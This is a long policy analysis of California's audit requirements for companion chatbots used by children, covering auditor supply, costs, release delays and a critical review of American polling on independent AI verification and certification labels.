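The shortage may be manageable at first, because the revenue threshold keeps the number of audits small. Suppose ten operators each need an audit, and each audit takes one team six months. If the operators spread their audits evenly over the 18 months between the start of the main duties and the first deadline, four teams could do them all. If everyone waits for the last six months, the state will need ten teams, and the operators will have reason to accept whoever is free. Staggering the deadlines would prevent this at no cost.

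Demand will rise sharply when the exemption ends. The Senate Committee on Appropriations couldn't find an objective count of operators in California, but cited an estimate that more than 100 companion apps are in use worldwide. A hundred audits every two years would take 25 such teams.

Accountants are numerous and could fill many of those places. But the DSA audits suggest that accountants alone wouldn't be enough, because the big accounting firms were the ones that declined to judge the algorithms. A team in which accountants check records while clinicians and AI specialists test replies would be harder to assemble but much more useful.

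The Chamber proposed a narrower system. The attorney general could request audit materials while investigating a company, and order an independent audit if there was credible evidence of significant risk or repeated violations. The state would encourage other companies to commission audits voluntarily. This would save money and auditors' time, and would work reasonably well for failures that parents can see, such as explicit messages on a child's phone. But it would work badly for a crisis detector that misses one case in ten, because often nobody outside the company would have the evidence needed to order an audit.

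The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* reports another suggestion, from Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813. Fathom wanted requirements tiered by each system's specific risks. That would direct scarce auditors to the riskiest systems, but someone would first have to rank the systems by risk, and a chatbot's revenue or stated purpose is a weak predictor of how it will respond to a lonely teenager.

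### What the state expected to pay

California's fiscal analyses mostly cover the government's own costs. Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) put the one-time cost of writing audit regulations at no less than the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Enforcement staff would cost a similar amount each year, and a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. The state's Department of Justice couldn't supply an estimate. The analysis includes no estimate of what operators would pay.

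The Senate's analysis of SB 1119 in May predicted "major" yearly costs for a public report on the audits but gave no figure. Legislators later dropped that report and the attorney general's audit regulations, which saved the state money but also gave up common rules that would have made audits easier to compare.

### When an audit delays a release

An audit can delay a product only when the law requires the audit before release. Adam's Law requires this for new chatbots from 2029 and for updates that the operator judges riskier for children.

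Suppose such an audit takes 12 weeks. If the auditor starts when the engineers finish, the release is delayed by 12 weeks. If the auditor spends the first eight weeks reading policies and checking controls while the engineers are still working, the delay is four weeks. An operator that needed a full 12-week audit for each of four major updates a year would have auditors at work for 48 weeks out of 52. That is close to the loop the Chamber described, and in this case every update would have to wait.

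Whether a delay does harm depends on the update. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 crisis conversations a month and mishandles 2% of them. Delaying an update for three months would mean 300 more mishandled crises if the update would cut that rate to 1%, or 300 fewer if it would raise the rate to 3%. Adam's Law sensibly requires an early audit only when risk goes up, but an operator that wants to release an update quickly has an incentive to conclude that risk hasn't gone up.

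A delay also matters less to a company if its competitors face the same one. A developer that volunteers for a slow audit may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas a legal duty delays both. Until 2032, Adam's Law requires audits only of large operators, so a startup could release a similar chatbot without waiting for an auditor.

### Products withdrawn or never built

Fear of losing useful products has already shaped California's policy. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He wrote that the bill might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of the technology (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2023 (Wicks)*, 2026). His concern was reasonable, because a chatbot that chooses its words partly by chance is capable of almost anything on rare occasions. But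 the problem was the bill's standard, which would have applied to operators with or without an auditor.

If a ban led operators to close their services to minors, some teenagers would lose a good tutor. In a letter supporting SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the figure, which doesn't measure how much the teenagers learn.

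Adam's Law makes leaving the children's market fairly easy, since an operator that bars minors avoids the audit. But an audit fee of 0.1% of revenue or less is unlikely to drive a company out by itself. Liability is a bigger threat, since the maximum penalty for a negligent failure affecting 2,000 children would pay for ten $1 million audits. In its June letter, the Chamber warns that uncertainty about liability may keep small developers out of the market. Character.AI announced its ban on minors before Newsom signed the law, so the ban can't be treated simply as an effect of the law's audits.

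Nobody can count the products that companies never built, but comparing operators on either side of the $500 million revenue threshold could show whether audits deter them. If audits do, operators just above the threshold should close their chatbots to children more often than those just below it, which face most of the same duties but no audit. There may be too few companies near the threshold to give a clear answer before 2032.

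### Could verification speed adoption?

Supporters of private verification argue that it can speed up the use of AI. A buyer who can't judge a chatbot must test it, take a risk, or go without. If 500 school districts each spent $20,000 vetting the same chatbot, the total would be $10 million. A $1 million audit they all trusted could replace much of that work. An insurer might also offer cover sooner, or at a lower price, if someone else had already examined the product.

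The argument is plausible, but the California debate offers only indirect evidence for it. The Los Angeles Unified School District, a very large school system, told legislators that it appreciated third-party oversight to ensure that safeguards work as intended, but it didn't promise to adopt a chatbot sooner because of that oversight. OpenAI listed independent audits among the provisions it supported. Startups are exempt until 2032, so this support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals. It suggests that a large operator finds the cost tolerable, at least for the milder audit in the final bill.

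The benefit also depends on what buyers can see. Under Adam's Law, a school gets only a high-level summary written by the operator. An insurer would want failure rates to price a policy, but the law doesn't require the auditor to measure them. TRUSTe's privacy seal showed that a mark can help sell a service without making it a good choice. Comparing similar products with and without an audit would give better evidence of whether schools approve audited products sooner, whether insurers charge less for them, and whether they cause fewer injuries.

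## Does the public want independent verification, even if innovation slows?

Most Americans say they want outsiders to test AI systems, and most say they would accept slower development in exchange for safety rules. These results don't show that most would accept slower development for the sake of independent testing. Someone can support outside testing until it delays a product they like, or want strict rules that a government agency enforces without private auditors. The only direct evidence on that trade-off comes from a survey by Fathom, the nonprofit behind SB 813. Respondents overwhelmingly called verification important even if it slowed innovation, but they split when they had to choose between verifying children's products before launch and getting them sooner.

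### Independent testing, with no cost mentioned

The highest figure comes from Verasight, a survey company that sponsored its own poll of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked about requiring AI companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% of respondents supported the idea (53% strongly and 36% less strongly), while about 11% opposed it.

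Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no "not sure" option. When Verasight asked the same people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and did let them decline to give an opinion, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have one. So some of the 89% probably had no settled view of third-party review and picked the answer that sounded responsible. The question also left out who would choose and pay the evaluators, and what would happen after a bad report. The result is good evidence that few people object to the idea, but weaker evidence of how many would defend it in an argument about its downsides.

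In a nationally representative 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% said independent experts, 48% said the government and 37% said each company. People could evidently choose more than one answer, and at least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government. Many people who want independent testing therefore don't see it as a replacement for government testing.

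Fathom polled Americans on the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that SB 813 creates. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% had a positive impression of the framework and 17% a negative one. A positive impression is weaker than support for a law, and Fathom promotes the model it polled on. The framework is also voluntary for companies, so the result doesn't show how people feel about compulsory audits like those in Adam's Law.

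Two surveys from early 2025 found support for oversight more broadly. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates AI regulation, polled 1,228 people between 19 and 21 January. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 73% preferred mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before release. Only 7% preferred no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. Respondents couldn't choose mandatory standards without an approval board, which probably raised the 73%. The result also doesn't measure support for private auditors, since the board would have been part of the government.

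The other survey, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), covered 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. The research organisation RAND asked them how important it was that a "responsible entity", such as the government or a nonprofit, oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor their safety. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose six or higher and 48% chose ten. That is strong support for oversight, but respondents could imagine whichever overseer they liked.

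### Safety rules at the price of speed

Gallup's 2025 survey also asked whether the government should keep safety and data security rules in place "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep, so some of the 80% may have been thinking mainly of privacy.

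Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigned against a moratorium on state AI laws, got a much lower figure from an online survey of 1,700 registered voters, which the Bullfinch Group ran for it between 6 and 11 September 2025. Its *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 57% wanted AI companies to face more government oversight, even if it meant slower progress.

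The 23-point difference probably comes mostly from the questions. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, and Demand Progress asked about adding government oversight. A voter who thought the existing rules were about right could agree with the first and disagree with the second. New audit duties are an addition, so Demand Progress's 57% may better indicate how people would react to them, although private auditors might be more popular than government overseers. In the same poll, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but Demand Progress mentions no downside for that question in its summary.

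Other pollsters have found majorities for caution with different wording:

- In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025).
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.
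- In March 2025 a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

Each of these questions has faults, but one sponsor's wording probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. Fox News, a progressive advocacy group and a think tank that wants America to win the AI race have little reason to slant a poll in the same direction.

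### Independent verification at the price of speed

For Fathom's most recent survey, Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated how important 20 principles were for a good future with AI, then considered the principles alongside their trade-offs, and finally chose between competing positions.

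Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% of respondents rated trust and verification as important "even if it slows innovation". For accountability, 87% said the same when the stated drawback was a liability risk for companies.

The 86% is the most direct evidence that the public would accept slower innovation in return for verification, but it's easy to overinterpret. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to rate verification as important, and they could have rated rapid innovation as important too. They had also just rated the same principles without any trade-offs, and some may have wanted to be consistent. The phrase also didn't specify how much slower innovation would be, and someone who would accept a four-week delay might not accept a two-year one.

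The last part of the survey forced respondents to choose, and there verification did worse. On child safety, Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that the public split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with ongoing monitoring. Yet 90% of respondents had said it was important that someone verify AI products for children as "safe" before use, according to Axios. (Fathom describes the 90% slightly differently, as the share who called child safety "very important".)

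These answers are compatible. A mother may think somebody should check a homework chatbot before her son uses it, and still prefer a monitored version in March to a verified one in September, after his exams. An independent body could also do the monitoring, so the split isn't a rejection of outside checks. The split matters most for audits that delay a release, which Adam's Law will require for new chatbots from 2029. The law's audits of existing chatbots every two years don't have to delay anything, so people on both sides of Fathom's question could support them.

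Fathom found that people were most closely divided on questions about American leadership and control. 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, until the risks are better understood. But only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI, while 41% preferred full American control. People may therefore mind slower innovation less than losing a race to another country. If so, opponents of audits would probably persuade more people by warning about competition with China than by objecting to red tape.

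The nearest comparable result is from AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), in which likely voters backed a formal government safety review of advanced models by 65% to 19% after reading that it might slow innovation. Only one survey covers verification by independent bodies instead, and the organisation that commissioned it advocates such verification. A second survey, from a sponsor with no position on independent verification, would be more useful than a dozen more polls about safety in general.

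### Polls about children and chatbots

The public also supports several of the standards that an audit under Adam's Law would check. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports on 2,036 interviews conducted between 28 August and 4 September 2025. Among respondents, 78% supported guardrails to keep children safe online when they use AI, and 76% supported guardrails to prevent users from developing an unhealthy emotional bond with an AI tool. In addition, 77% wanted to stop AI from just telling people what they want to hear, which is close to the sycophancy that California's legislators struggled to define. Fathom listed these guardrails without specifying who would check them.

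The Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation that promotes marriage and family life, asked voters to choose between protecting children from chatbots and the interests of the industry. Child protection was the choice of 90%, including 95% of Kamala Harris's voters and 89% of Donald Trump's, according to Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows*. Few people would tell a pollster that an industry's growth matters more than children's safety, so the result is little guide to what they would give up for it. A parent might hesitate more if protection meant losing an AI tutor that their daughter uses every evening.

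Common Sense Media polled 1,022 voters about a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% opposed the ban, including 68% of Republicans, on the grounds that it could roll back protections for children. This opposition is relevant to audits because all binding audit duties in the United States come from states. However, the result combines opposition to the ban with one reason for it, and some opponents may have had other reasons.

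A later survey by Common Sense Media (2026) found that parents and children aged 12 to 17 agreed on the need for safeguards, although the children were generally more optimistic about AI. Children's views are rare in this debate, even though they are the ones who would lose access to a chatbot or have strangers read their conversations.

None of these results isolates support for auditing companion chatbots. Even a large majority for California's shelved ballot measure wouldn't have shown that voters cared about audits, because, according to Common Sense Media, the measure combined them with age checks, parental controls and limits on advertising.

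### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats and Republicans differ little on independent review. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported it. Gallup found a somewhat larger gap on keeping safety rules even if development slows, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents in favour. AIPI found no gap in January 2025, when 74% of each party favoured safety mandates with government approval.

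The parties are much further apart on whether the government has regulated enough. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many Republicans therefore seem to like the idea of outside review without wanting much more regulation. A bill that requires such review could lose some of their support, particularly if opponents call it regulation.

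The age pattern depends on the question. In Verasight's survey, support for independent review rose from 84% among adults under 30 to 94% among those 65 and over, and strong support rose from 45% to 60%. But in the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than older voters to prefer a slower pace, and voters 65 and over were among those more inclined to forge ahead.

Attitudes to China may explain the difference. Fox asked people to choose between careful development and staying ahead of countries like China. In Verasight's survey, 29% of the oldest group were very concerned about the United States falling behind China, compared with 16% of the youngest. Older Americans may want outside review more than younger ones do, but also be more willing to give up caution when a rival is catching up.

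Fathom found that "super-users", who use AI heavily, were consistently the most willing to trade governance for speed. They are also slightly more Republican, younger and more often male than other people, so their use of AI may not be the reason for this willingness. Gallup also found that 56% of people who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible trusted it to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who wanted to keep the safety rules.

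If familiarity does make people less cautious, support for verification could decline as more people use AI. But a single survey can't show whether familiarity has that effect or enthusiasts started using AI first. Following the same people for several years would help. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults, found that AI use and self-reported knowledge had risen significantly in a year, while trust stayed low and largely unchanged. That is some evidence against a rapid shift in attitudes.

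### Whom people trust to do the checking

Fathom has repeatedly asked people whom they trust to ensure that AI has proper guardrails. The table gives the share who expressed trust, with figures by party from the 2025 survey.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Everyone, autumn 2025 | Everyone, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 59% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 55% | 41% | 50% | 61% |
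| Federal agencies | 40% | 50% | 33% | 42% | 51% |
| Elected officials | | | | 35% | 37% |

The ranking of experts, companies and agencies by public trust is more reliable than the measured levels of trust. Trust in all three rose by 9 to 15 points in about five months, a large increase given that public opinion hadn't changed in the previous year. A change in the question or the sample could account for some of it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also found the opposite trend for companies, with people less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

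In the 2025 survey, Fathom described the experts as "including those from groups representing the public interest", which might have made them more appealing. But 54% also trusted "independent organizations" without that description, so it probably didn't matter much.

Companies do worse when the alternative is the government alone. In Verasight's survey, 49% of respondents said the government should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% said the companies should. More people trusted the government than Anthropic to judge a model, by 30% to 14%, but Anthropic and the Trump administration were publicly disputing a new model at the time. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, and some were probably taking sides in the dispute.

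Verasight's respondents were also suspicious of rules that AI companies propose. Only 9% thought such proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. So if people knew that OpenAI helped shape Adam's Law, some might trust the law's audits less.

Trust in government oversight depends partly on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that, by February 2026, the parties had switched places in their confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Fathom likewise found that Republicans trusted federal agencies more than Democrats did, by ten points, but the gap for independent experts was only three points. This is a practical argument for independent verifiers, because audits have to continue when the presidency changes hands.

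This trust may not extend to the auditors that California's laws provide for. Someone who tells a pollster they trust independent experts may be picturing a university scientist rather than a firm that the operator chose and pays. Pollsters could test this by telling only half of the respondents that the operator pays the auditor.

People are less sure who should run AI systems than who should test them. When RAND asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". Public-private and multinational partnerships were the most popular of the organisations listed. Sargent and colleagues also found that people who considered monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. Respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey put international scientific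 organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops.

British opinion looks similar, though the evidence is second-hand. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites figures showing that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. Only 15% think there is enough regulation now, and 84% worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. A regulator with enforcement powers can do much more than a private auditor who writes a report, so these figures don't show that Britons want California's system. They also don't measure whether Britons would accept slower innovation.

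### The surveys compared

All the surveys in the table except the last are American. Where a survey asked several questions, the table shows the one most relevant to verification or to the trade-off with speed.

| Survey | Sample | What people supported or chose | Result | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025, in Transformer | 1,228 people | Safety mandates with approval by a government board | 73% | None |
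| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter AI rules | Majority | Less competitive companies |
| RAND, March–April 2025, in Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 adults | Monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI | 78% rated its importance six or more out of ten | None |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Adults, nationally representative | Testing by independent experts | 72% | None |
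| The same survey | The same sample | Keeping safety and data security rules | 80% | Slower development |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | 2,036 interviews | Guardrails to keep children safe when they use AI | 78% | None |
| Fathom on IVOs | National survey | Positive impression of the IVO framework | 67% | None |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 1,700 registered voters | More government oversight | 57% | Slower progress |
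| Institute for Family Studies, in Inside Telecom | Voters | Protecting children from chatbots | 90% | Industry growth |
| Common Sense Media | 1,022 voters | No federal ban on state AI laws | 70% | None |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Adults | Slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters | Slower development |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Registered voters | Careful development | 8 in 10 | Less rapid progress against rivals such as China |
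| Fathom, January–February 2026 | 2,036 people | Verification rated as important | 86% | Slower innovation |
| The same survey, in Fathom's summary | The same sample | Verification of children's products before launch | Split | Slower deployment |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | The view that government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | None |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Formal government safety review | 65% | Slower innovation, among other objections |
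| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | None |
| British figures, in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | British public | An independent regulator with enforcement powers | 89% | None |

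## How firm is that public support?

Americans consistently prefer some safety check on AI to none, but the size of the majority depends a lot on the question's wording and the alternative offered. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would still support independent auditors if this had a specific downside. Most people also use AI products without waiting for an outsider to verify them, and very few rank AI among their most important political issues.

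### Questions that almost anyone would agree with

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 86% agreed. It's hard to see why anyone would disagree, since the statement didn't mention what the switch would cost or who would control it. It was also vague. In the institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an off switch can mean anything from controls on computer chips to cutting the power to a data centre, so two people could both agree and want very different things.

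People also tend to agree with plausible statements from the other side. TechNet, a trade association that objected to the audits in Adam's Law, sponsored a poll of 2,065 registered voters in June 2025. In its *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), 69% agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench big AI developers and make it harder for small ones to compete. Few of those voters are likely to have studied how state laws affect competition between AI companies.

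Making people choose between two options shows how firm their support is only if both options are attractive. In Common Sense Media's *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws*, 86% of voters preferred protecting children and teenagers from dangers online, and 7% preferred generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. Like the question about chatbots and the industry's growth, this one doesn't show what people would give up for protection.

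Many respondents also know little about the checks they support. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) examined what people expect from seals of trust on AI systems. Participants wanted verification the most, although they understood verification seals the least. This is reasonable, since most drivers want a mechanic to check their brakes without knowing how to do it themselves. But their support could change as they learn how audits work.

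Sponsors with opposite interests can each find majority support for their positions. TechNet (2025) reported that 76% of voters prefer a single national AI development policy. Seven months later, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of large technology companies, reported that voters believed by two to one that states should be able to pass their own AI regulations. AIPI offered a middle option, that states should regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and half of its respondents chose it. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar them from regulating. Someone who wants a national law eventually and state laws in the meantime could have been in the majority in both the TechNet and Tech Oversight Project polls.

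### What AIPI's wording tests found

AIPI described three approaches to advanced AI and asked voters to choose between two at a time. Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. Under "guardrails", companies would have to meet safety and security standards. Under a temporary ban, nobody could build more powerful systems until research had proved them safe.

Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. But they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for almost exactly the same ban was 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation than when it was guardrails. There was a similar but smaller shift on local data centres, with 57% preferring a ban to allowing them without AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferring a ban to allowing them with guardrails. The AI Policy Institute interprets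 support for banning advanced AI as mostly a refusal to leave it unregulated, which seems right.

Support for independent verification could depend just as much on the alternative offered. The 89% who backed independent review in Verasight's poll had no other policy to choose from. Some of them might have preferred government testing, or letting companies test their own products and face large fines for failures.

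AIPI also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Oversight policy | For | Against, or for the alternative | Argument against it in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| A focus on safety review rather than on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | The need to innovate quickly and beat foreign competitors |
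| Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
| Government-led rather than company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
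| National-security testing by government experts | 59% | 23% | Too much government influence, slower development |

AIPI's report states that its forced-choice questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but the question that produced the 78% figure contains no objection to guardrails. That question does mention bioweapons and AI that evades human control.

Four of the questions in the table included a warning that oversight could slow innovation or development, and support in those four ranged from 59% to 71%. The policy also changed from one question to the next, so the difference between 78% and 59% doesn't measure the effect of the warning.

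Part of the difference may come from who does the testing. Among Democrats, 72% supported the bill that makes companies run tests, but 56% supported testing by government experts. The drop was smaller among Republicans, from 72% to 65%. Democrats may distrust the Trump administration's experts, but AIPI didn't ask about an independent body.

Its methodology describes split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings, but the published results don't give the size of any such groups. If the same people answered all eight questions, they would have read about bioweapons and cyberattacks several times, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

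To its credit, AIPI published its questions in full, which makes this kind of criticism possible. It also had the pollster YouGov repeat some of them in 2023, with similar results. This is evidence that AIPI's online panel isn't unusual, but YouGov used the same wording, so the repeat couldn't detect a slanted question. AIPI's summary slightly overstates the support it found. In one chart heading, AIPI claims that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but only 62% of them chose required review and 61% chose government-led standards.

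Even with these faults, the survey is good evidence that voters in both parties prefer mandatory rules to none, because a 70-point lead is too big for wording alone to explain. But it's poor evidence of how many would support a particular law after a campaign against it. Such a campaign may persuade younger voters more easily, since only 50% of those under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review.

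### Slowing AI as a goal and as a side effect

The clearest sign of reluctance comes from *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), for which Short and MIT researcher Stephen Casper asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 policy proposals in March 2025. Most respondents supported each proposal except slowing the overall pace of AI development, which had 38% support. Labels on AI-generated content were the most popular, with 91% support.

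The margin of sampling error in a survey of this size is about six points, so a 53-point gap is too large to be due to chance. But the sample covers only workers in three states, so the national figure could differ.

TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a 2026 YouGov poll in which 71% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 38%, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a policy to slow it.

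The answers a poll offers also affect its results. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two polls from 2023. In AIPI's, 72% preferred slowing AI down. In the AIMS survey, where people could also say that the pace was fine, 30% did so and 49% said it was too fast. In January 2024, Verasight summarised the arguments on both sides and let people choose neither. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% leaned towards slowing down, 24% leaned towards speeding up, and 29% chose neither.

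Gallup found 80% support for safety rules when it presented slower development as a possible side effect. Short and Casper asked about slowing AI as a goal. Audits are closer to Gallup's case, because their purpose is to find faults and any delay is a side effect. The 38% is therefore weak evidence against audits, but it suggests that opponents might campaign by claiming audits are meant to slow AI down, which was the least popular of the 18 proposals.

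### China, jobs and prices

Polls that mention China can produce opposite results. America's New Majority Project (2024) told voters that slowing American AI could make China and its Communist Party the world leader, then asked whether Chinese leadership or rapid AI development in the United States was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More chose Chinese leadership. TIME reported on an AIPI poll in which a large majority were sceptical that the United States should race ahead, unconstrained by domestic regulation, to compete with China.

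The first question asks people to accept that slowing down could put China ahead, and the second makes the race sound reckless. Neither question is about a 12-week audit of a chatbot, which is unlikely to decide which country leads.

Support seems to fall when a policy requires a specific national sacrifice. In Fathom's 2026 survey, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control, Axios reported. But worry about rivals can also be a reason to support controls. When AIPI asked about priorities for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. A supporter of audits could point out that an auditor can check how easily a foreign spy could steal a model.

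Concern about jobs probably helps the case for caution, since people who fear being replaced may see slower development as a benefit. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities. CBS News (2026) also found that a majority expected AI to take away American jobs.

Higher prices could be a better argument for opponents, but the closest evidence isn't about AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Voters Oppose Proposed Antitrust Regulations for Technology Companies* reports an industry poll on antitrust law in which 67% of voters worried that more government regulation of companies would raise prices. The sponsor was campaigning against the legislation, and parents who worry about prices in general might still pay an extra dollar a month for a verified chatbot.

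### Choosing between whole policies

A conjoint experiment makes it harder for respondents to agree with everything, because they have to choose between two proposals. The proposals' features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants read about the benefits and risks of using AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and then saw proposals for each use. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, relied on either government or technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level.

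Proposals that promoted safety won about 56% of the time and those that promoted innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

These figures understate the preference somewhat. If the features varied independently, both proposals had the same objective in about half of the pairs, so the objective couldn't affect the choice. For the overall figure to be 56%, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal in about 62% of the remaining pairs. That is a clear majority, but well below the 90% that some child-safety polls report.

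The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. Americans also preferred government authority to company authority. But across all seven countries, people had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace.

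This is better evidence than a simple poll that people will favour safety over innovation when they have to choose. But the experiment presented innovation as an objective, not as a delay of a specific number of weeks. The private option was self-regulation by technology companies, so the result can't show what people think of independent auditors. Lundgren and Tallberg also didn't test proposals about children's chatbots.

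### Do certification labels change what people do?

If people value verification, a credible label should make them more willing to use a product. The experiments disagree about whether it does.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found sizeable effects in three studies. Participants imagined using a fictional AI system, such as one that screens job applications, and rated their intention to use it on a seven-point scale. A label for "trustworthy AI" raised the average rating by 1.1 points in the first study, which had 128 participants. In the second, with 232, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points, and one that listed the principles behind it raised it by 2.5.

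Both of those studies recruited people through social media and direct messages. The third surveyed 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the effect shrank to 0.55 points. The effect didn't differ significantly between high-stakes uses, such as hiring, and low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. The researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received a label, which may have made it look suspicious. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, so a voluntary scheme could put pressure on companies that don't join.

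*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to behaviour. The researchers asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to let an adviser invest. One group read that their AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation known for inspecting cars. Another read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that their AI adviser worked correctly. A third group had an AI adviser with no assurance, and the fourth had a human adviser.

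| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI with a TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust between the three AI advisers were small enough to be chance. Learning whether the investment had made or lost money affected trust much more. The effect may have been weak partly because the certificate came with a warning that it didn't ensure that the adviser worked correctly. A careful auditor would include the same warning.

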